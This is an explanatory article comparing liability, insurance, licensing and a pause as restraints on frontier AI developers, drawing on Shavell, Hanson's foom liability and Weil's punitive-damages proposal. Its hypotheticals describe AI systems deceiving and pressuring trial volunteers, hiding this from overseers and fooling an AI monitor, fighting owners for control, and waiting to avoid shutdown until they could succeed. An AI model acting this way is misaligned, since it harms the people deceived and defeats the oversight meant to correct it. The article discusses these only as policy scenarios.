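# How AI safety advocates have answered proposals for liability instead of licensing or a pause

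## How liability, insurance, licensing and a pause would each restrain an AI developer

A company that builds advanced AI systems can harm people who never bought anything from it. Governments can restrain such a company in two broad ways. They can impose an *ex ante rule*, a legal requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a mandatory test, a licence or a ban. Or they can rely on *ex post liability*, an obligation to pay that arises only after someone has been harmed. Some economists and lawyers want liability, usually backed by insurance, to be the main restraint on AI developers. Responses from AI safety researchers and advocates range from qualified support to outright rejection.

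The argument took shape in 2023. An open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. US senators began to discuss licences. The country had hardly any rules written for AI development, but it did have courts in which injured people could sue, and some writers proposed to build on those, among them the economist Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*

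### One developer under six restraints

Suppose a company has finished training a powerful general-purpose model and is deciding whether to release it. Release would earn the company $400 million, which is also the model's total benefit to the world. There is a 1 per cent chance that a criminal will use the model to write a computer worm that does $100 billion of damage. Another round of safety work would cost $300 million and cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, and they are far more precise than any that a real developer has.

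The expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion without the safety work and $200 million with it. The work is worth doing because it lowers the total cost of release, including the price of the work, from $1 billion to $500 million. But that is still more than the model is worth, so the company should withhold the model until someone finds a cheaper way to make it safe. A company under no legal constraint would skip the work, release the model and keep the $400 million. Assume for now that the company can pay any judgment against it.

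*Tort law* is the mostly judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Its default standard is *negligence*, which means a company owes damages only if the victims prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Courts decide what reasonable care required by looking to precedent, safety statutes, expert opinion and industry custom, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Suppose a court would expect the safety work. The company would then do the work for $300 million rather than face $1 billion in expected damages, and it would owe nothing even if the worm spread. It would still release the model because it would come out $100 million ahead, and strangers would bear the remaining $200 million of expected harm.

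Economists describe this as a failure to control the *level of activity*. Steven Shavell shows in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that a negligence rule can lead people to take the right amount of care and still leave them doing too much of a dangerous thing. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

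Under *strict liability* the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Release now costs it $500 million even with the safety work done, so it holds the model back. The court must still measure the harm and trace it to the company, but it does not have to work out how much care would have been right. Holding the model back is the right result if the company collects the model's full value, but AI development also benefits people who pay nothing for it, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. If this model were worth $600 million to the world and the company still earned only $400 million, strict liability would block a release that did more good than harm.

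Ordinary damages are *compensatory*, meaning they match the victim's loss, and *punitive damages* are added on top. Shavell is generally wary of punitive damages, since a company that expects to pay more than the harm it does will take too many precautions, but he makes an exception for injurers who often escape liability. If victims could trace the worm to the model in only one case out of four, the company would expect to pay only a quarter of the harm, and courts could correct this by awarding four times the loss whenever a claim succeeded. Weil would also use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of *uninsurable harm*, which is harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for, up to human extinction. Courts would award them after a *near miss*, a smaller accident from a failure that could have ended in catastrophe.

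*Compulsory insurance* would oblige the company to buy cover for the full $100 billion before release. Suppose strict liability applies and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. An insurer that can inspect the safety work will charge $1 billion if the company hasn't done it and $200 million if it has. The company then faces the same sums as under strict liability, but pays them in advance and with certainty. An insurer that cannot tell whether the company did the work must charge the same premium either way, so the company gains nothing by spending the $300 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

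Under *licensing*, the company needs official permission before it trains or releases the model. If an official made the safety work a condition, the company would do the work and release the model, as it would under a well-run negligence rule. The official could also refuse permission if they judged the remaining risk too high. Both outcomes depend on the official knowing what the safety work achieves, but not on how rich the company is or whether victims find a lawyer. A licence also needs *pre-harm enforcement*, meaning penalties or court orders against unsafe conduct before anyone has suffered. Legislatures can leave that enforcement to officials, or they can write a *private right of action* into the statute, which lets individuals sue under it.

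A *pause* takes the decision away from the company by barring everyone from developing more capable systems, temporarily or indefinitely. The model is not released or, if the pause began early enough, is never built. On the figures above, that is the right outcome. But a pause would also block a model with the same risks that was worth $2 billion, at a net loss of $1.5 billion. This calculation depends on someone being able to quantify the risk and on known safety work reducing it. Even Weil, who favours liability, thinks that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety.

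### When US courts impose strict liability

American courts reserve strict liability for a short list of activities, and blasting is the standard example. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, makes the blaster liable "regardless of the amount of care used". States adopted the rule at different times, and Maine's highest court did so only in 2009, after the Dyers sued a drilling company over damage to their property. Open Casebook reprints the judgment.

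The general test appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges often follow although it does not bind them. An activity is *abnormally dangerous* if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use (section reproduced in *Strict Liability*, teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School). Keeping a tiger falls under a separate rule for wild animals. Simons (2009) notes in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the drafters saw a range of specific doctrines in this area, not a single rule.

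Shavell (2018) calls it a serious mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities, because this exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread. He would have courts consider only how dangerous the activity is. The United States is the only country he found with this limit, and its courts interpret "common" broadly.

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that an AI developer could conceivably be held strictly liable under this test. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models (the most capable ones at any time), and the risks might prove unusually large if, for instance, the models could carry out cyberattacks by themselves. But a court could just as easily describe the activity as supplying software that many people use. Judges are also slow to extend strict liability to new activities, often because they conclude that ordinary care would remove most of the danger.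 And they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control, which would make it harder to win a claim about a model that the developer has already released.

*Products liability*, a separate set of rules for defective goods, is stricter than negligence in some states. The few courts that had considered the question had mostly held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. There was little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. Even a negligence claim over the imagined worm would be uncertain, because a court might treat the criminal as an *intervening cause* that relieves the developer of liability, at least if the misuse was unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI experts and from the companies themselves make that defence harder. Tort law also differs from state to state,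 and states have disagreed on the comparable question of whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. A legislature could settle any of these points by statute.

### Shavell's four factors

Economists compared liability with regulation long before either was proposed for AI. Later writers rely on Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. It compares the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might not be sued, and what each system costs to run.

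Liability usually has an advantage over regulation because a company tends to understand its own operations better than an official does, and the threat of damages leaves the decision with the company. A regulator who cannot tell one company's risks from another's has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect a wide gap in expertise between AI companies and their regulators. Regulation can have the advantage if a whole industry underestimates a danger that officials understand. The threat of damages will then prompt too little care, because companies respond only to the damages they expect to pay.

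Liability is a weaker deterrent when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued, but neither problem weakens regulation. Suits are unlikely when harm is hard to trace or spread so widely that no single victim has much reason to go to court. Shavell usually illustrated this with pollution. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an AI example in which a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved, let alone which company's.

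Liability costs less to administer than regulation where accidents are rare. Courts and lawyers act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) centres on this contrast. The saving can disappear when one source harms millions of people and each has to prove a loss.

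Shavell judged that actual practice matched these factors fairly well. Societies rely mainly on liability for typical accidents between private parties, and they directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that someone with $30,000 will regard an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly as they would one that creates $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million.

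A formula from a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this together with the chance of escaping suit. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society wants the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company with assets *y* that faces suit with probability *q* will instead minimise

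*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

Larger damages can make up for a low *q* but not a low *y*, because a bankrupt company that cannot pay the original damages cannot pay a multiple of them.

The table applies this to the imagined developer, assuming that every accident leads to a lawsuit. It leaves out the effect of safety spending on the company's remaining assets, as Shavell does. Costs are in millions of dollars, and the model still earns $400 million.

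| Rule and assets | Expected cost without safety work | Expected cost with safety work | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay in full | 1,000 | 500 | Holds the model back |
| Negligence, can pay in full | 1,000 | 300 | Does the work and releases |
| Strict liability, $35 billion | 350 | 370 | Skips the work and releases |
| Negligence, $35 billion | 350 | 300 | Does the work and releases |
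| Strict liability, $10 billion | 100 | 320 | Skips the work and releases |
| Negligence, $10 billion | 100 | 300 | Skips the work and releases |

If the company has $10 billion in assets, neither rule gives it enough reason to take proper care. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $100 million, less than the $300 million it would have to spend to avoid it. At $35 billion, negligence surprisingly gets a better result than strict liability, though it is the milder rule. Under negligence, proper care frees the company from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes the payment less likely. Shavell proves that negligence does better over a certain range of assets.

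Such a company won't insure itself voluntarily either. Full cover for the $10 billion developer would mostly cover the other $90 billion, which it could never lose. If insurance is compulsory and the insurer can inspect the safety work, the developer faces the full $500 million and holds the model back, as a richer company would. Shavell considers other remedies, each with a drawback. The state could bar companies with too few assets, but this would also exclude some that could have paid for the *expected* harm. Extending liability to a parent company helps if the parent has money and some control. Criminal penalties reach managers who have no more money to lose, but place a heavy burden on society. Direct regulation of safety works only as well as the regulator's knowledge allows. In his later survey, Shavell adds a tax equal to the expected harm. The imagined developer could afford that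 tax, at $1 billion or $200 million, provided officials could estimate the probability of harm.

### Substitute, supplement or stopgap

People who call for AI developers to face liability may want different things. Some want liability as a *substitute*, with damages and insurance replacing licences, mandatory tests or a pause, which is called a *liability-first proposal*. Others want it as a *supplement*, so that developers follow rules that apply before any harm occurs and also pay for the harm they do. Others want it as a *stopgap*, relying on the courts until a legislature passes adequate rules, without committing to what should happen afterwards.

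Shavell's model shows when to combine liability with safety regulation. If companies can always pay for the harm they cause and always face suit, liability alone gives the best result. If those conditions fail moderately, liability and a safety standard together do better than either alone. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be by itself, because the threat of damages pushes the most dangerous companies to exceed it. If the conditions fail badly enough, no company does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing to regulation. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine them. Negligence liability alone works poorly under uncertainty, and a fairly modest safety standard can correct this.

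A person can hold more than one of these views at once. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap while the United States lacks regulation of frontier AI, and as a supplement after that. They reject it as a substitute, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. The views lead to different positions on a *liability shield*, a law that protects companies from suits, either outright or on condition that they meet some standard. If a bill offered developers a licence, and immunity from damages as long as they kept to the licence's terms, someone who wanted liability instead of licensing would oppose the whole bill. Someone who wanted both would accept the licence and oppose the immunity, while someone who wanted liability only as a stopgap could vote for the bill as it stood.

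## What the liability-first proposals ask for

Hanson and Weil both think that after a near miss, a developer should compensate the victims and also pay for the risk of catastrophe. They disagree about how a court should calculate the extra sum.

### Hanson's foom liability

Hanson published his plan, *Foom Liability*, on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2023. *Foom* is a nickname for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself very fast and escapes its owners' control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he dislikes policies that work well only if someone has estimated the risk correctly. He wanted a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger was high and little harm if it was low.

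In Hanson's account, foom kills everyone only if several things happen. Someone gives an AI system the task of improving itself. The system finds a huge, secret innovation that is useful across a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. It becomes an agent with broad aims, and its values change radically as it grows. Its owners either notice nothing worrying or fail to act until the system can hide its plans or overpower them.

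Because the scenario is so specific, Hanson thinks there should be many near misses for every case in which all of it happens. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free of its owners but lack the broad abilities needed to do existential damage. If developers had to pay for these near misses, and pay more for the closer ones, they would work to prevent them, and he expects that work to help prevent the worst case too. The plan therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes.

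Hanson would make liability strict because nobody yet knows what proper care against foom looks like. He would add punitive damages to make up for harms that escape a penalty, and compulsory insurance for damages beyond the owner's wealth. The amount owed would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *D* is the damages and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, and *F* is a factor greater than 1. Whoever adopts the policy chooses both. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

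- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it had a wide scope of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

The table shows what a developer would owe for $10 million of harm if *M* were $1 million. Hanson proposed no values for *M* or *F*, so the values here are only illustrations.

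| Conditions that contributed (*N*) | Damages if *F* = 2 | Damages if *F* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 2 | $44 million | $99 million |
| 4 | $176 million | $891 million |
| 6 | $704 million | $8 billion |
| 8 | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

The top row keeps the policy cheap if the risk is low. If AI systems never do anything resembling foom, developers pay little more than they would under ordinary strict liability. The fixed sum *M* matters most when a frightening failure hurts almost nobody. With six conditions met and *F* at 3, an accident that cost its victims only $10,000 would cost the developer about $736 million, compared with about $7 million without *M*.

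Hanson hoped that people who accepted the general idea would only need to argue about the values of *M* and *F*. That would still leave a lot to argue about, because raising *F* from 2 to 3 multiplies the largest award in the table by about 26, and people who think foom is likely would presumably want a higher *F* than people who don't. Under the formula, risk estimates have little effect on the policy for ordinary accidents, but much more for the accidents Hanson designed it to deter.

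Hanson chose strict liability so that courts would not have to judge how much care was enough, but his fifth condition requires them to decide whether the owners were negligent in monitoring the system. The second and third conditions are broad enough to cover any commercial AI agent that can do many kinds of office work. If such an agent wiped a customer's records by mistake, a court could find that both conditions contributed and multiply the damages by nine (with *F* at 3), even though nothing about the accident suggested that the system was getting out of control.

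The blogger Peter McCluskey, in a post also titled *Foom Liability*, read the plan as partly a response to the calls for a pause. McCluskey at first thought it would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to favour it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban likely to pass. McCluskey suggested that the most ambitious labs worldwide should have to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and argued that whoever had to pay would have better reasons than politicians or officials to study the risks carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, told Hanson that the scheme might help if it applied worldwide.

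### Weil's three-part plan

Weil, who teaches at Touro University and came to AI from climate policy, set out his plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose draft dates from January 2024. The plan has three parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that scale with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he was to give there in February 2026 lists the same three. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, knew of no earlier scheme like it except Hanson's.

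Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but in episode 28 of AXRP he explained why he doesn't want the equivalent for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it by the tonne, but a flood victim could never show whose emissions caused the flood. Weil thinks AI differs on both points. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how much care went into them, and nobody can yet measure this reliably before release. But when AI hurts someone, the harm usually comes from one particular system, so the victim can find out whom to sue. He describes liability as a "misalignment tax", which developers could reduce by making their systems safer.

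Under the first part of the plan, courts would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A single accident might involve one company that built a general model, another that adapted it for a specialised task, and a third that sold the result. Weil would apply strict liability to each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous and hold the others liable only for negligence. In most states, the victims could collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which could recover a share from the rest.

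The paper also proposes a broader view of which harms a developer could have foreseen, and a change in how courts value a death. US tort awards usually leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Weil considers this a defect in the law generally, and a more serious one where the danger is mass death.

The insurance requirement would bar a developer from deploying a dangerous model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would bring in a decision-maker more cautious than an AI company. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concedes that the requirement is partly an ex ante rule.

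He would also accept specific safety requirements, as long as the statute included a *savings clause* stating that complying with them does not protect a company from suits. He puts liability first mainly because it does not require the government to know how to make an AI system safe. He doubts that even the leading labs know this, and doubts still more that Congress does. He told Filan that a ban on models above some level of capability would be extremely hard to enforce around the world, while liability would be "a much easier lift".

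### The price of a near miss

Weil's punitive damages are the most original part of the plan. He illustrates them with an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools the less capable AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

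Weil regards this as a lucky escape. A system with longer-term goals, or a better understanding of its own situation, might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. The people who deployed this one could not have known that it would give itself away over something so limited. They therefore risked a catastrophe, and Weil thinks they should pay for taking that risk.

In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average harm of $1 trillion, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. If each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages, the company pays that $2 billion plus the $10 million in compensatory damages.

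The full formula, in Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also covers accidents in which different victims suffer different kinds of injury. One plaintiff's punitive damages *S* are

*S* = *U* × (*Cₚ* / *Cₜ*) × (*Eₚ* / *Eₐ*)

*U* is the total expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. (Weil calls this *N*, but it is a different quantity from Hanson's *N*.) *Cₚ* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *Cₜ* is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. In the clinical trial, each participant's share of that total is one hundredth, and one hundredth of $2 billion is $20 million.

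The last fraction depends on *elasticity*, which measures how much the precautions that prevent an injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *Eₚ* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, *Eₚ* is 0.2. *Eₐ* is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

The same system might also have injured another 100 people, again at $100,000 each, through simple dosing errors. If the elasticity is 1 for the deceived volunteers and 0.2 for the victims of the dosing errors, the average is 0.6. Each deceived volunteer would then receive about $16.7 million in punitive damages, and each victim of a dosing error about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now charged for the deception, which had more to do with catastrophic risk. Weil wants to prevent developers from escaping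 the charge by fixing only the small, visible faults. A developer that reduced compensable harm but left the catastrophic risk alone would save on compensation but still expect to pay the same punitive damages, unless it eliminated compensable harm altogether.

Weil defines *Cₜ* as expected harm but suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, as in the worked example. Suppose the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, so the formula gives each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in total. A one in ten chance of paying $20 billion costs the company $2 billion in expectation, the same as the risk it created. If the jury instead uses the actual harm of $10 million, the company expects to pay only $200 million for the same risk. For the scheme to work as Weil intends, juries would have to award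 far more than the example suggests, unless the near miss was close to certain.

The sums also become very large when extinction is possible. Weil says a developer whose system created a one in a million chance of extinction should pay a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. By Filan's rough figure, US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the developer would owe about $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. As Weil understands it, insurance policies are usually capped at around $10 billion. He would spread the $80 billion over all the related near misses, but an insured company with few assets of its own could pay the full amount only if there were at least eight near misses.

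### What a jury would have to estimate

Juries routinely estimate ordinary losses, even vague ones like pain and suffering, but the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways in which a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system was capable of it and estimate how likely the system was to do it if it could. The sum of the expected harms would be a minimum for *U*, since the list may be incomplete. He names METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as the kind of evaluators who could help.

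Courts would also need to decide which harms are too large to compensate. Weil's paper sets the threshold at $1 trillion, but he told Filan that he would start with a low figure and let companies prove that they could insure more. If a company could buy a $100 billion policy, it would pay ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of greater harm would count towards punitive damages.

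Weil argues in his *Centerpiece* essay that juries have an advantage over regulators because they decide after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and so have more information about the risk. But his formula limits how far a jury can use what it has learnt. *U* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the model, given what the company knew or should have known. The accident can show evaluators which dangers to examine, and it may expose warning signs that the company missed, but it is not supposed to raise the estimated probability merely because it happened. Juries might find it hard to keep it from doing so when the company's product has poisoned people.

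He expects juries to be free of consistent bias, but not to be accurate. If some juries overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, a developer would still expect to pay about the right amount. But this works only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion, and the developer has $2 billion. It would then expect to pay only $1.1 billion, because it could not pay $1.8 billion of the larger award.

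### The legal obstacles

Weil admits that current law would block his punitive damages in most cases. Plaintiffs have to show malice or recklessness, and he thinks most victims of AI accidents could not. Courts have also been reluctant, on constitutional due process grounds, to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, although some precedents allow it. In the clinical-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

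He replies that state courts made the malice rule and could change it. Economists who study law have long objected to the rule, because a careful company can escape paying for harm just as a reckless one can. He would still prefer legislation, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and a statute could make that clear before the first accident, whereas courts must wait for a case. A legislature could also drop the malice requirement, but it could not simply repeal a constitutional limit on the size of awards. That limit would also be a problem for Hanson's multiplier, which reaches 81 with only four conditions met and *F* at 3.

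Cristian Trout takes these objections further in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), arguing that this use of punitive damages has no precedent, may violate the Due Process Clause, and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Trout also doubts that courts could find harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risk, and adds that a company ordered to pay such damages might not learn from the award what to fix. Trout would have the government insure developers against the largest harms and charge each one according to its risk. Developers would learn directly from the price what the government considered dangerous, with much less litigation. This avoids awards too large for a developer to pay, but officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

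### The two formulas compared

Hanson fixed his formula in advance to limit the discretion of judges and juries, according to Weil, who has discussed it with him. Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary and doubts that it would limit discretion much, since several of the eight conditions come in degrees and a system might be "sorta kinda self-improving". He also sees no good reason to give all eight the same weight.

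| | Hanson | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the multiplier | Lawmakers choose *M* and *F* in advance, and the jury counts the conditions | The jury, case by case, with help from experts |
| What the extra damages track | How closely the accident resembled foom | The expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate |
| What the jury must decide | The victims' loss, and whether each of eight conditions contributed | The victims' loss, the total compensable harm, the catastrophic risk at the time of the decision, and the elasticities |
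| Where the extra money goes | Mostly to a broad group beyond the victims | To the victims, with a portion for an AI safety fund |

The clinical trial shows how much discretion each version leaves the jury. With *M* still at $1 million and *F* at 3, Hanson's formula gives at least $99 million, because the system was clearly acting as an agent and clearly deceived people. A jury might add that it had a wide scope of tasks, which makes $297 million. If the jury also thought that the owners had monitored it negligently, the figure would be $891 million, and if it counted the concealment as a fight for control, $2.7 billion. Under Weil's method, the company owes $2 billion in punitive damages if the jury believes the expert who puts the risk at 0.2 per cent, $200 million if it prefers an expert who says 0.02 per cent, and $20 billion if it prefers one who says 2 per cent. Both methods leave a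 wide range, but Hanson's limits what the jury can argue about, because jurors could not count more than eight conditions however worried they were.

Hanson's formula also covers fewer dangers than Weil's. Suppose terrorists use a model to design a pathogen that kills a few people and nearly starts a pandemic before dying out. Only two or three of Hanson's conditions could apply, because the model didn't deceive anyone, fight its owners or improve itself, and the award would be modest. Weil's *U* includes misuse by people, so the developer would owe the expected cost of the pandemic.

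Filan suggested a compromise in which experts would work out a simple formula that roughly matched Weil's. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into a statute and require juries to follow it, but he didn't think anyone yet knew enough to produce one.

### Other proposals and economists' models

Other writers have taken up parts of these plans. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain applications and wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable risks. It would combine these with lighter regulation of demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars. Weil is a fellow at the institute.

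A newer proposal, *shared residual liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), would make frontier AI companies share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. Each company would then have a reason to reduce its rivals' risks as well as its own, for instance by giving away a safety technique it would otherwise keep secret. Weil's plan lacks this incentive. His earlier essay lists safety research among the things companies would underfund even if they paid for all the harm they caused, because much of the benefit goes to others. A version of the shared-liability proposal on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that regulators move too slowly for frontier AI. For example, a rule that required safety audits only for models above a certain size would soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous.

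Economists who have modelled the problem give liability a smaller role than Hanson or Weil does. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing alone produced the best result for society. Combining compulsory testing with liability for developers came close if tests were cheap, even when developers could lose only a limited amount. This supports Weil's view that approval without liability is inadequate, but they did not recommend liability without rules that apply before harm occurs.

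Guerreiro and colleagues moved further from liability in a May 2026 version of the paper, which considers developers who disagree about the risks and a regulator who can't observe what each of them believes. Under those conditions, a tax on expected harm fails to produce the best outcome. They recommend what amounts to a form of licensing, in which a regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must undergo a limited trial, and then uses the results of the trial to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome.

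Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, come closest to a formal defence of what Hanson and Weil propose. They study products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but might also carry an extreme risk of harm that no company could pay for in full. They find that charging the maker more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even when it reduces research spending, because the higher charge discourages companies from giving their products too much autonomy. But they also find that liability cannot produce a fully efficient result when companies can direct research specifically at the extreme risk. A later abstract by Chen and Hua adds that regulation to limit that risk can do better.

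## Whether liability can deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue

Hanson, Weil, and Chen and Hua all consider charging developers more than the harm done in ordinary accidents in order to prevent a far worse one. They take this indirect route because an AI system that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a claim. Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, raised this as the obvious difficulty for any liability scheme. Set out in steps, the objection is:

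1. Liability restrains a developer only through the payments it expects to make.
2. After human extinction, nobody remains to sue, to judge the case or to pay.
3. So the risk of extinction adds nothing to the payments a developer expects.
4. Liability therefore gives the developer no reason to reduce that risk.

Weil accepts the first three steps for ordinary compensation and extends them beyond extinction. A disaster might leave survivors but no working courts, or it might cost more than anyone could pay. In the magazine Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and use up any plausible insurance, which is the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation isn't feasible. If so, ordinary damages don't address most of the problem, even if extinction is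 very unlikely.

Developers would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful regardless of the law. Weil considers this incentive far too weak. He asks Filan to compare a one in a million chance of destroying the world with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, while at $10 million a life, the expected loss to everyone is about $80 billion.

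The weak point in the objection is the move from the third step to the fourth. A penalty for one thing can prevent another if the same precautions prevent both. Drivers who slow down to avoid speeding fines also kill fewer pedestrians. Hanson and Weil make the same kind of argument about AI:

1. A system that could cause a catastrophe will probably cause a smaller accident first.
2. The accident will injure someone in a way that a court recognises.
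3. The victim will trace the injury to the developer and win.
4. The precautions that prevent such accidents also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
5. Developers foresee all this and take the precautions in advance.

Weil told Filan that for liability to deter a catastrophe, a dangerous system must be very likely to have at least one near miss before it does something far worse, but thousands aren't needed. In principle, none has to occur, because developers who expected to pay for near misses might work hard enough to prevent them all. Filan thought ten cases would still be much better than one, since some victims never sue and juries vary. Weil agreed, "at the risk of seeming callous" about the people hurt.

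### How large the award has to be

Suppose that releasing a model carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs *L*, and a probability *q* of a near miss that ends in a judgment against the developer. The developer will never pay for the catastrophe itself. If its expected payment is to equal the expected harm from the catastrophe, the award *A* must satisfy *qA* = *pL*, so

*A* = *pL* / *q*.

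If *p* is 0.2 per cent and *L* is $1 trillion, *pL* is $2 billion. If *q* is 0.1, the award has to be $20 billion, on top of compensation for the victims.

*q* can be 0.1 even if near misses are common. Suppose that a dangerous system has an even chance of causing a visible accident, that two thirds of such accidents injure someone in a way the law recognises, that three fifths of those victims identify the developer and sue, and that half of those suits succeed. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1.

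If the correct award is more than *y*, the most a company can pay, the company will expect to pay *q* × *y*. In the table, the expected harm from catastrophe stays at $2 billion and only the chance of a judgment varies.

| Chance of a judgment (*q*) | Award needed | Expected payment if the company can pay $10 billion | Expected payment if it can pay $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
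| 0.1 | $20 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.01 | $200 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.001 | $2 trillion | $10 million | $100 million |

Weil understands insurance policies to stop at roughly $10 billion. A company with that much cover and few other assets faces the full charge only if *q* is at least 0.2. If near misses are frequent, the awards become manageable, because *q* can then stand for the expected number of judgments. With ten expected judgments, each award would need to be only $200 million.

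Weil's formula for punitive damages includes *q* implicitly, because it divides the victims' actual losses by the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. If juries estimate that expected harm correctly, the awards add up to *pL*/*q*, as they should.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests a shortcut under which juries would count only the harm actually done, and the awards would fall to *pL*. A statute could require juries to use the expected harm instead, but they would have to estimate two small probabilities, and mistaking a *q* of 0.01 for 0.02 would halve the award.

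### Whether smaller accidents come first

Hanson expects many near misses because foom requires so many things to go wrong together. Filan worried that very capable systems might behave in only two ways, either causing no trouble or doing something terrible and getting away with it. A system that understood its position would see that a small theft could get it shut down, and would wait until it could succeed. People who expect foom often reason this way. They also expect capabilities to grow so fast that a system would spend little time in the range where it might try something and fail.

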